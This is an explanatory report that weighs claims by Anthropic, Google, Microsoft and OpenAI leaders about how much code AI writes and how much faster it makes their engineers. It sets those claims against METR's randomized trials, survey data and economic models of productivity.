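# Claims by AI company leaders and staff that AI speeds up their own engineering, and the evidence for them

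## What would show that AI speeds engineers up?

Engineers at Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI use their own companies' AI models to write software in their daily work. Leaders and staff at the four companies have said how much of their code AI writes and how much faster it makes them. AI forecasters follow these figures closely because a company whose AI makes its own researchers much faster may build better AI sooner.

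Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. In a survey Anthropic published in December 2025, its staff estimated that AI had made them 50% more productive. These figures measure different things, and none converts directly into another. AI can write half of the code while the work takes as long as before, eight times as much code may have far less than eight times the value, and people can misjudge their own speed.

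### Code, time and value

*Code share* is the fraction of a body of code that AI wrote. Suppose an engineer merges 200 lines in a week, meaning that colleagues accept them into the shared codebase that the company's products run on, and AI wrote 180 of them. The code share is 90%. If AI also wrote 800 lines of one-off scripts for the engineer, counting those too raises the share to 98%, though the engineer's week was the same. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was forecasting a code share when he said in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code. Code share doesn't show whether AI saved time, because the engineer may spend as long explaining, checking and repairing the 180 lines as typing them would have taken.

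*Output* is the amount of code, which companies count in lines or in pull requests (proposed code changes that engineers submit for review before merging). If an engineer merged 100 lines a week before AI and merges 200 now, output has doubled. Kwa (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and studies how AI affects developers' productivity, gives reasons why useful work may not have doubled too. AI may use more lines than a person would to do the same thing. People with AI also produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Staff at METR, for example, have used it to build a viewer for the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo all of a project's statistics for one sanity check.

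*Speedup* is how many times faster a piece of work goes with AI than without it. A bug that takes an hour to fix by hand and 40 minutes with AI gives a speedup of 1.5x. Nobody observes both times, because an engineer who has fixed the bug with AI does not then fix it again by hand. When METR (2026) calculated time savings from its staff's sessions with coding agents, it could get the rough time with AI from the transcripts, but it had to estimate the time without AI.

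*Value gain* is how many times more valuable a person's total work is with AI than without it, allowing for changes in which tasks they do. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard for some data. The dashboard would have taken far longer by hand, so the speedup is large, but the project hardly needed it, so the value gain is small. METR surveyed 349 technical workers about both speed and value between February and April 2026. The median answer for speed was 3x, while the same workers' medians for value ranged from 1.4x to 2x depending on the question's wording. These figures are the workers' own estimates, and METR found many of the respondents through its own networks.

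*Serial labor acceleration* applies the idea to a whole company. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt defines it as the factor by which every employee would have to speed up in everything they do, including meetings and thinking, to keep the company exactly as productive without its AI. If employees would have to work 1.5 times as fast to make up for losing the AI, the serial labor acceleration is 1.5x. This is a demanding measure. Greenblatt points out that multiplying the number of employees by some factor would help much less than speeding up the existing ones by that factor, and that the share of lines written by AI is hard to convert into an acceleration at all.

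### When only part of the job gets faster

Engineers do much besides writing code. They also settle designs, review colleagues' changes and sit in meetings, and a tool that speeds up the coding leaves the rest as slow as before. Let *p* be the share of working time that AI affects and *s* the speedup on that share. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − *p*) for the unaffected part plus *p*/*s* for the affected part, and the overall speedup is the old time divided by the new:

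overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If writing code takes 40% of an engineer's time and becomes 3 times faster, the whole job takes 0.6 + 0.4/3, or about 0.73, of the original time, which makes it about 1.36 times faster. Even if writing code took no time, the other 60% would remain, so the overall speedup could not exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67 times. So an engineer can truthfully report that AI has tripled their coding speed even though their projects speed up much less.

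The formula applies to a fixed mix of tasks, but in practice people do more of the tasks that have become faster. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. If AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document, the same work takes six hours. That is a speedup of 8/6, or 1.33x, which matches the formula's result for *p* = 0.5 and *s* = 2. If the engineer uses the two spare hours to write four more pull requests, the full day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, so the speedup measured on the new mix of tasks is 12/8, or 1.5x.

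METR shows that the value gain lies between these two numbers, provided that the engineer knows how much AI helps with each task and divides the day to get the most value from it. If value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, for instance, the gain is about 1.41x. The range widens quickly as AI improves. In a second example, where AI makes pull requests five times faster, the speedup is 1.67x on the old tasks and 3x on the new ones, and the value gain is 2.24x. So an engineer who estimates how long last week's work would have taken without AI will tend to arrive at the highest of the three figures, because that work includes tasks that would have taken too long to be worth doing without AI.

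The same reasoning applies to counts of output. Kwa observes that if the mix of work stayed fixed, someone who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their code, however fast they coded, because each extra piece of code would need the usual amount of other work. An eightfold rise therefore means that the mix has shifted (or that the code has become more verbose), and the formula for partial speedup then gives something closer to a lower bound than an estimate.

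### METR's 2025 trial

A randomized trial can supply the missing comparison. It assigns AI use by chance, so a difference in results can be attributed to AI. In one earlier experiment, developers with AI finished 56% faster, but the task was to write a very basic web server, which is unlike most professional work. Others followed real work and found 14% to 51% more output, counted in lines of code, code submissions or pull requests. AI can inflate all three counts by making code wordier or by splitting one change into several.

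Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, set out to avoid both weaknesses. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour to work on projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the list was fixed beforehand, using AI could not increase the number of tasks counted.

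On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. They recorded their screens and logged how long each task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and the average task took about two hours.

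Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) from 2% to 39% longer. The developers therefore worked at about 0.84x their speed without AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut.

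The trial's most useful result for interpreting the companies' surveys is that skilled developers, judging work they had just done, estimated on average that AI had cut their time by 20% when it had increased it by 19%. They could tell long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts of task times correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI, 0.59 without), but they misjudged the difference that AI made. The measured times also came from the developers' own logs, but logging the hours spent on a task is much easier than estimating the hours it would have taken under other conditions, which is what respondents to a productivity survey have to do.

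The slowdown is a narrower finding. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: the developers' excessive faith in AI, their deep familiarity with the code, the size and age of the projects, the tools' unreliability, and the models' lack of unwritten knowledge about each project. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and the slowdown was worse on the kinds of task they knew best. They also wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance in so small a sample (p = 0.16), but it fits the suspicion that developers can produce more code while taking longer to finish their tasks.

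Those conditions put any newcomer, human or AI, at a disadvantage. Becker and colleagues warn that their result is compatible with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that better models might well speed up these same developers. The trial also had only sixteen participants, and the lower end of its confidence interval is close to no effect. An engineer at an AI company in late 2026 may know a large codebase as well as the participants did, but works with far more capable tools. The trial is therefore poor evidence about how fast anyone works now, though it is good evidence that confident self-reports can be wrong by about 40 percentage points.

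### The follow-up, and why METR distrusts it

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, where they said they considered the data unreliable.

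AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and by 4% for the new recruits, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These are speedups of about 1.22x and 1.04x. Both intervals include no effect, so taken at face value the results are weak evidence of a modest gain.

METR (2026) says the trial's estimates probably understate the true speedup because of selection effects, which are distortions that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. During 2025 many developers took up agents, AI tools that carry out a programming task over many steps on their own, and a growing number no longer wanted to do half of their work without them. Some declined to take part. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they were holding back certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them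 by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial was therefore missing the developers who expected most from AI and the tasks on which they expected it to help most.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which it thinks probably made the selection worse. That would push the estimates down further, though METR attributes most of the change to developers' rising expectations of AI. Developers who run several agents at once, or who work on an unrelated task while an agent runs, also find it hard to say how long any one task took. METR calls such timings unreliable and does not say which way they err. It also does not say which way some lesser problems would move the estimates. Developers sometimes abandoned tasks that they had to do without AI (one finished none of them), and some reported that the quality of the finished work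 differed with and without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026), uses METR's published data to estimate how much the missing tasks could matter. AI cut task time by 6% over the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing and that their savings resembled these higher figures, which raised the overall cut to about 20%. TFD calls the exercise rough, and it draws only on tasks that developers were willing to risk doing without AI, so it doesn't capture much larger savings, such as a task that takes 2 hours instead of 20.

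METR thinks it likely, mostly from talking to participants, that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much more. The companies' claims are hard to check because the best method for checking them stops working once engineers refuse to go even a day without AI. Their refusal suggests that they find the tools valuable, but the developers in the first trial also thought that AI was helping them.

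METR has since run a pilot in which everyone does the same task, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026). Participants had eight working hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster, and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. This design prevents participants from holding back tasks and doesn't require anyone to give up AI. But the speedup is relative to the older model, so it doesn't show how either model compares with working by hand.

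## Did AI come to write 90% of code when Amodei said it would?

Amodei made his forecast on 10 March 2025, while answering a question about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He said that a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was not far off, and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He also said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" in which AI writes "essentially all of the code". The deadline for the 90% forecast was therefore 10 September 2025. The twelve-month forecast is hard to prove wrong, because he said only that it "may" happen.

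Amodei also said programmers would still have to specify what an app should do, decide on its overall design, make it work with other people's code and judge whether the design was secure. He thought AI would eventually take over these tasks as well, but gave no date.

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean all code written by anyone, and a photo caption on the article changed "may" to a flat prediction. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, interpreted the forecast the same way when he responded that week that AI might write 20% to 30% of code. Amodei's later defences of the forecast concern Anthropic and some of its customers.

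### Everyone's code

In early September 2025, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, whether the forecast had come true, and Claude gave it an F. Based on industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. The founder of one AI startup thought 90% was plausible for the visible parts of websites and apps, but put the share much lower for the systems behind them.

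A chatbot's digest of surveys is weak evidence, but figures from the following January are consistent with it. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, cites a study in *Science* which found that AI wrote about 29% of the US-authored Python functions it examined on the code-hosting site GitHub. The share was lower in other countries. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, put the share at most businesses outside Anthropic at 20% to 40%. These sources count different things, but their figures are all far below 90% and much closer to Krishna's guess. On this reading, the forecast was badly wrong at six months, and AI was still not writing essentially all code at twelve.

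The forecast may since have come true for everyone's code, about a year late, but the evidence is weak. GitHub received about a billion commits (saved batches of changes) in all of 2025, and by mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, according to Anthropic, about fourteen times the 2025 average. If AI caused the whole increase, it now produces more than 90% of commits. But commits vary greatly in size, and many of the new ones may belong to projects that nobody uses.

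### Anthropic's own code

In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and that people thought his forecast had failed because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true "on many teams", though not uniformly. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* changed "many teams" to "most teams". It also reported Amodei as saying that teams had become roughly ten times more productive.

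Ryan Greenblatt disputed the claim that month in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Greenblatt concluded from Amodei's remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and about 50% across the company. Counting all code that was at all useful, including scripts run only once, would bring the share closer to 90%, but Greenblatt thought few listeners would understand "the code" that broadly. So even on the reading most favorable to Amodei, the forecast had probably missed its deadline, unless one-off scripts count. The 50% figure is an outsider's estimate, but Anthropic had published no measurement to compare it with.

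Greenblatt also doubted that 90% would mean much even if it were true, and guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing that share of their code. AI makes it easy to generate code of very low value, which greatly increases its share of the code but adds little useful output. Staff at an AI company may also use AI more than the work requires, to learn how to use it well and to test their own product. One reader objected that engineers are still responsible for the quality of the code they merge. This reader would have expected a productivity gain of at least 4x if AI wrote 90% of merged code. The disagreement can't be settled from code share alone, because the gain also depends on how much of an engineer's job is coding.

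Greenblatt objected most to Amodei not admitting that his forecast was wrong. Amodei had an incentive to imply that it had come true and that AI was advancing quickly. But Anthropic's plans for limiting catastrophic risk depend partly on people trusting what it tells them about its models. Greenblatt advised readers to give little weight to Amodei's offhand figures and more to precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about its models.

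The incentive has, if anything, grown since, because claims about how much of Anthropic's work Claude does now also bear on what the company's shares are worth. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted draft papers for a stock market listing, the same week that it published its most detailed figures on code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the public version as putting self-improving AI at the core of the company's business plan.

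Greenblatt gave Amodei credit for making a short-term forecast at all, and worried that criticism would discourage others from doing the same. In trying to score the forecast, Greenblatt took Amodei to mean that there was about a 65% chance of AI writing 90% of code within six months. Greenblatt expected Anthropic's code to take nine to fifteen months to reach that level, which means between December 2025 and June 2026.

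The figures since then fit that estimate fairly well. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote that AI had written all of his code for more than two months and "pretty much 100%" of the company's. A company spokesperson told Nolan that the company-wide figure was 70% to 90%. Two days earlier, Kahn had written in the same magazine that the forecast was largely true of Anthropic, but his evidence was that Claude had written almost all of a single product.

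Amodei gave his fullest reply in February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, asked him how much more productive AI had made engineers, rather than how many lines it wrote. Amodei said the 90% forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, but called it "a very weak criterion". He described a scale that starts with AI writing 90% of the lines, then all of them, then doing 90% of an engineer's whole tasks (including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos), then all of those tasks, and ends with a 90% fall in demand for engineers. He complained that people had mistaken the first step for the last. That is a fair defence against critics who expected mass layoffs, but it doesn't address the timing, since only weeks before, an Anthropic spokesperson had given a range for AI's share of code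 that started at 70%.

Anthropic published a measurement in June 2026. As of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. According to a footnote, the company's leaders had given higher estimates, of 90% or more, because they included scripts and experimental code. Stan (2026), *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*, used the merged-code figure in its headline, while The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* used the broader estimate.

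The same footnote gives two reasons why 80% may be too low. Anthropic's system for tracing merged lines back to Claude misses some that Claude wrote. Also, some of the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude were generated automatically by ordinary software, not typed by a person. For example, if the system attributed 82 of every 100 merged lines to Claude, other software generated 10 and people typed 8, Claude's share would be 82% of all the lines but 91% of those written by either Claude or a person.

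Anthropic doesn't publish the size of either effect, but both seem large, judging by its other figures. For every 100 lines an engineer used to merge, there were now 800, of which Claude wrote at least 640. The remainder, up to 160 lines, could exceed the engineer's entire former output. Engineers who have largely stopped typing code are unlikely to be typing more of it than before, so much of the remainder is probably Claude's work or automatic output. Claude may well have written 90% of the merged code that wasn't automatic by May 2026, eight months after Amodei's deadline. His twelve-month statement, "essentially all", was by then close to true of Anthropic's code on the wide count but not yet true on the narrow one.

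The latest figure is 90%, from LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a French article of 27 October on Anthropic's listing papers. The headline does not distinguish merged code from all code, so the figure may reflect a rise since May or just the wider count again. Amodei made a more cautious claim in June 2026, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* only that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies". Anthropic has also begun to publish the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which it put at 26% in September 2026, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). This suggests that people can still lead most of a company's R&D when AI writes nearly all of its code.

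### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise in merged lines per engineer per day is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because line counts measure quantity, not quality. It says it does not reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad the count. Many of its staff thought that Claude's code was still worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. People also have to review all this code, which has become a bottleneck.

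Some of the extra code has been useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the fixes did not save four years of an engineer's time.

Anthropic gives two baselines for its claim that engineers now ship eight times as much code. Its introduction uses 2021 to 2025, while the fuller account later uses 2024. Lines per engineer held steady from 2021 to 2024 but rose during 2025, reaching 2.5 times the earlier level by the last quarter, so the increase would be somewhat less than eightfold against an average that includes 2025. The figure is also a mean, though Anthropic attributes it to "the typical engineer". A few people who merge very large amounts of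 code can raise a mean considerably, and Cherny reported merging 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before.

In July 2026 Kwa tried to calculate what an eightfold rise implies about serial labor acceleration among Anthropic's researchers, counting only the help that AI gives with code. The calculation treats the value of a researcher's work as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. It uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

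value = (code)^*β* × (other work)^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, value is multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.83. Extra code brings diminishing returns in this model, since doubling it raises value by only 41%. The result is still higher than the 1.78x given by the formula for partial speedup, because that formula assumes a fixed mix of tasks.

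The Cobb-Douglas formula also makes a particular assumption about how well code can substitute for other work, and Kwa tried others. If code is a poorer substitute, extra code is less useful without more of the other work. Researchers would then spend less of their time coding, and would have had to code about 23 times faster to reach eight times the output. If code is a better substitute, they would spend most of their day on it, and coding about five times faster would be enough. The overall answer changes little across these cases, ranging from 2.75 to 2.91. This is partly luck, because the opposing effects cancel when output has risen about 7.4 times, which is close to eight.

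The share of time spent coding matters much more, and Kwa acknowledges being unsure of it. The same formula gives 2.3 if coding was 40% of the job and exactly 2 if it was a third.

Two corrections lower the estimate. The first is that AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a quick chart, more than high-stakes code, such as the program that runs a large experiment. Kwa assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so a speedup of about 3 times on high-stakes code would mean about 23 times on low-stakes code. This lowers the overall estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much of the old coding time went on low-stakes work. The second correction is for wordier code. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who worked both with and without AI added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could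 use it. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces eight times the code to about 4.4 times. With both corrections, the overall estimate is between 1.84 and 2.08.

Kwa nevertheless settles on a central estimate of about 2.5, because wordiness can't explain the timing of the rise. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter, and then to 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models were not much wordier than the old ones. The estimate also assumes that AI gives no help outside coding. If AI made the other half of the job 1.3 times faster, the original 2.83 would become 3.22.

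Kwa thinks the true figure can be below 2 only if at least one of three things is happening on a large scale. AI's code could be more than twice as wordy as a person's. Researchers could be producing a lot of code that AI lets them write more than 20 times faster but that is only 5% to 20% as valuable as their normal code. Or they could be spending time on code that does nothing for their research, perhaps because coding with AI is fun. This last possibility would undermine the whole method, which relies on researchers dividing their time sensibly between code and other work.

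Others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Nate Rush, a co-author of the 2025 trial, finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure. Rush argues that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times, which gives about 1.6x in the simple formula. He worries more about whom the average covers. Anthropic counts anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, so the figure could shift as salespeople start to write code or occasional contributors stop. Anthropic has published nothing that shows whether 1.6x or 2.5x is closer to the truth, but it could narrow the range by checking how much of its new code anyone uses.

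Amodei's estimate is far lower than either. He told Patel in February 2026 that coding models were giving "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up". He did not define the term, but in economics "total factor" refers to all inputs together, which for an AI company include computing power and staff. That would explain part of the gap, since faster coding does not supply more chips. The question also encouraged a low answer, because Patel had asked why the company with the best coding model wasn't pulling away from its rivals, and a small speedup would explain that. Still, Amodei usually has reason to make AI's effect sound large, so a small number from him is more believable than a large one. He added that the speedup had been about 5% six months earlier, too little to notice. Around that time, he was saying that Claude wrote 70% to 90% of Anthropic's code.

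## What do the figures from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI show about speed?

In August 2025, *14 ways Googlers use AI to work smarter* (Fitzpatrick, 2025) reported that AI was helping to generate 30% of Google's new code and had raised engineering velocity by an estimated 10%. Engineering velocity is Google's term for how much engineering work it gets done in a given time. The share of new code that AI helps generate has since risen to 75%.

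### What Google's percentages count

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then "reviewed and accepted", according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that the share reached 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026.

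An earlier figure from Google engineers does not fit this steady rise. In June 2024, four months before Pichai's announcement, Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024) already put the share at 50% in *AI in software engineering at Google*. They divided the number of characters in accepted AI suggestions by the sum of those characters and the ones engineers typed, excluding pasted text.

Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, found that the share for the same four weeks of March 2025 was 70.6% without pasted text and 28.7% with it, even though they ignored very long pastes and whole files. These results imply that engineers pasted about 146 characters for every 100 that they typed or accepted from AI. Counting pasted text lowered the share by 42 percentage points, nearly as much as the whole rise that Google has reported since October 2024.

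The 28.7% is close to the 30% that Google's executives gave a few months later, so they may have used the same kind of count, though the paper doesn't connect the two. The count may have changed later. In January 2026, *Over Half of Google's Production Code Is Now AI-Generated* (2026), a post by Roo Code, which sells coding tools, quoted Google's Paige Bailey describing the 50% as a share of the code that engineers check in each week, that passes review and that nobody rolls back. This measures merged code, whereas accepted characters include text that an engineer later deletes. As a post on dev.to points out, Google's announcements of the 75% don't specify whether it refers to lines, accepted suggestions or merged changes. Google's engineers are clearly using AI for much more of their code than in 2024, but some of the increase could come from counting differently.

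### From 30% of the code to 10% more velocity

In June 2025 Pichai told the podcaster Lex Fridman that about 30% of code used AI suggestions "or whatever it is", but that "the most important metric" was the increase in engineering velocity, which he put at 10%, according to a transcript on Amplenote. A Google spokesperson told Business Insider at the time that the company measures how many extra hours of engineering capacity AI tools create each week. This measure depends on an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI.

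The two percentages are compatible. Suppose engineers spend 40% of their time writing code, and AI writes 30% of the characters. If coding time fell by the full 30%, the whole job would take 12% less time, a speedup of about 1.14x. But engineers also have to read the suggestions and reject the bad ones. If that uses up a quarter of the time saved, the job takes 9% less time, a speedup of about 1.10x. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show that the gain could be only 10% even if AI's code is good and the measurement is right.

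The ratio between velocity gain and AI's share of code has varied even inside Google, so a 75% code share doesn't imply that the 10% gain has grown in proportion to 25%. Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* reports that in 2022 AI wrote only 2.6% of the code added by engineers who had an early completion tool, yet the time they took over each round of coding fell by 6%. AI can also help without writing any code. Fitzpatrick credits the velocity gain partly to code review, testing and migrations. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions* reports that when Google asked its engineers in late 2025 how AI had affected their work, finding information was among the four activities they mentioned most.

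When Google announced the 75% share, it gave the example of a complex code migration that agents and engineers had completed six times faster than was possible a year earlier. Google chose this example, and migrations suit AI well because moving existing code to a new system or format often involves making similar changes in many places. If migrations took up 5% of engineers' time, making every one of them six times faster would speed up the company's engineering by only about 4%. The sixfold figure also doesn't measure the gain over working without AI, because engineers already had AI tools the year before.

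404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* reports that staff were mocking Google's AI tools on internal channels while Pichai was publicizing the 75% figure, joking that AI was bad at coding and made their jobs harder. The memes come only from employees who chose to post them, so they don't show how common the complaint is. There are other signs of discontent with Google's own tools. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports friction among employees because some teams at Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, are allowed to use Anthropic's Claude Code.

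### Nadella's "maybe 20%, 30%"

On 29 April 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, on stage how much of Microsoft's code AI was writing. *Microsoft CEO Nadella* (Crouse, 2025) quotes him as answering "maybe 20%, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos today" and adding "and some of our projects are probably all written by software". Repos, or repositories, are where a company keeps its code.

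Journalists understood the same sentence in different ways. Crouse's version, without commas, can mean that AI wrote up to 30% of the code in the repositories and that some projects were entirely AI-written. GeekWire put commas around "and some of our projects", which applies the 20% to 30% to both the repositories and the projects. The Verge's *Up to 30 percent of some Microsoft code is now written* gives the phrase as "in some of our projects", which limits the figure to those projects. SiliconANGLE's *Satya Nadella says AI is now writing 30% of Microsoft’s code* (2025) applies the figure of up to 30% to everything in the repositories.

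It is hard to believe that AI wrote 30% of all the code in Microsoft's repositories. People have been adding to that code for decades, and AI would have had to write three lines for every seven of theirs. Nadella probably meant recent code or certain projects. His phrase "written by software" could also include code generated by ordinary programs, which have long done this without AI. He did not define the unit or the period, and The Verge noted that it was unclear how Microsoft was measuring. His answer is weak evidence of AI's share of the code, and it is no evidence about speed because he did not say that anyone was working faster.

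### Experiments with older tools

The evidence about speed from Microsoft and Google is better, but it concerns tools that are now several generations old. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui et al., 2024) reports three field experiments, at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed large company. Each company gave randomly selected developers access to an AI assistant that suggested code completions. Across all 4,867 developers, those who used the assistant completed about 26% more tasks, measured in pull requests. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which implies a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more.

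Google's own randomized trial measured time instead. Paradis and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 of the company's engineers the same realistic programming task, some with AI features and some without. They estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. Since everyone had the same task, AI could not inflate the result by increasing the number of changes, as it could in the field experiments. But a single task provides little evidence about the rest of an engineer's week, a weakness that Tabachnyk and colleagues later pointed out in studies of this kind.

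Their study therefore looked at ordinary work, comparing about 36,000 Google developers who started using Transform Code during 2024 with 18,000 who did not. Transform Code edits code according to a short written request. They measured how each group's output changed over the same months and attributed the difference between the two changes to the feature. Adopters submitted 17.5% more code changes a month, with an interval from 15.9% to 19.0%. The effect was largest in the first two months, possibly because the tool was new and exciting.

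The narrow interval accounts only for statistical noise. Developers chose when to start using the feature, and Tabachnyk and colleagues acknowledge that someone might start just when moving from planning to coding, and would have submitted more changes anyway. This is a serious possibility because the time developers spent actively coding each change, adjusted for its size, did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Unless the changes got smaller, adopters must have submitted more of them mainly by spending more time coding. AI may have freed that time by helping with other work (adopters' searches for information became 3.6% shorter), or adopters may have reached a phase with more coding to do.

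A long randomized trial would settle the question, but Tabachnyk and colleagues say a drawback of such trials is that some engineers have to go without the tool for months. METR's second trial had much the same problem. None of these experiments tested agents that carry out whole tasks, so the gains in 2026 could be larger or smaller than their results.

### OpenAI's completed tasks

OpenAI's figures come closer to measuring finished work. On 18 November 2026 the company published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which estimates how often its agents complete the tasks researchers give them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from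 13% to 35%.

The rate of unaided success varies widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, wrongly counts the other 75% as failures, though agents may have completed some of those tasks with a person's help. OpenAI's September post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), reports that a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

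To calculate a speedup from a completion rate, we also need to know how much time people spend on the tasks they delegate. Suppose a researcher delegates three-hour tasks, spends half an hour explaining and checking each one, and redoes the failed ones by hand. At a completion rate of 46%, the average task takes the researcher 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or 2.12 hours, a speedup of about 1.4x. At March's rate of 23%, the speedup would have been only 1.07x. If explaining and checking took an hour and a half, delegating would make the researcher slightly slower even at 46%. The example is pessimistic in assuming that failed attempts are useless, but we can't tell from the completion rate alone which case is closer to the truth.

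Even the doubling since March may not be entirely due to better agents. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they have learned which tasks agents handle well and delegate more of those, the success rate rises without any improvement in the agents. Researchers who come to trust agents may also give them harder tasks, which would lower the rate. In the September analysis, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and left out those with an unclear outcome, which adds another source of error.

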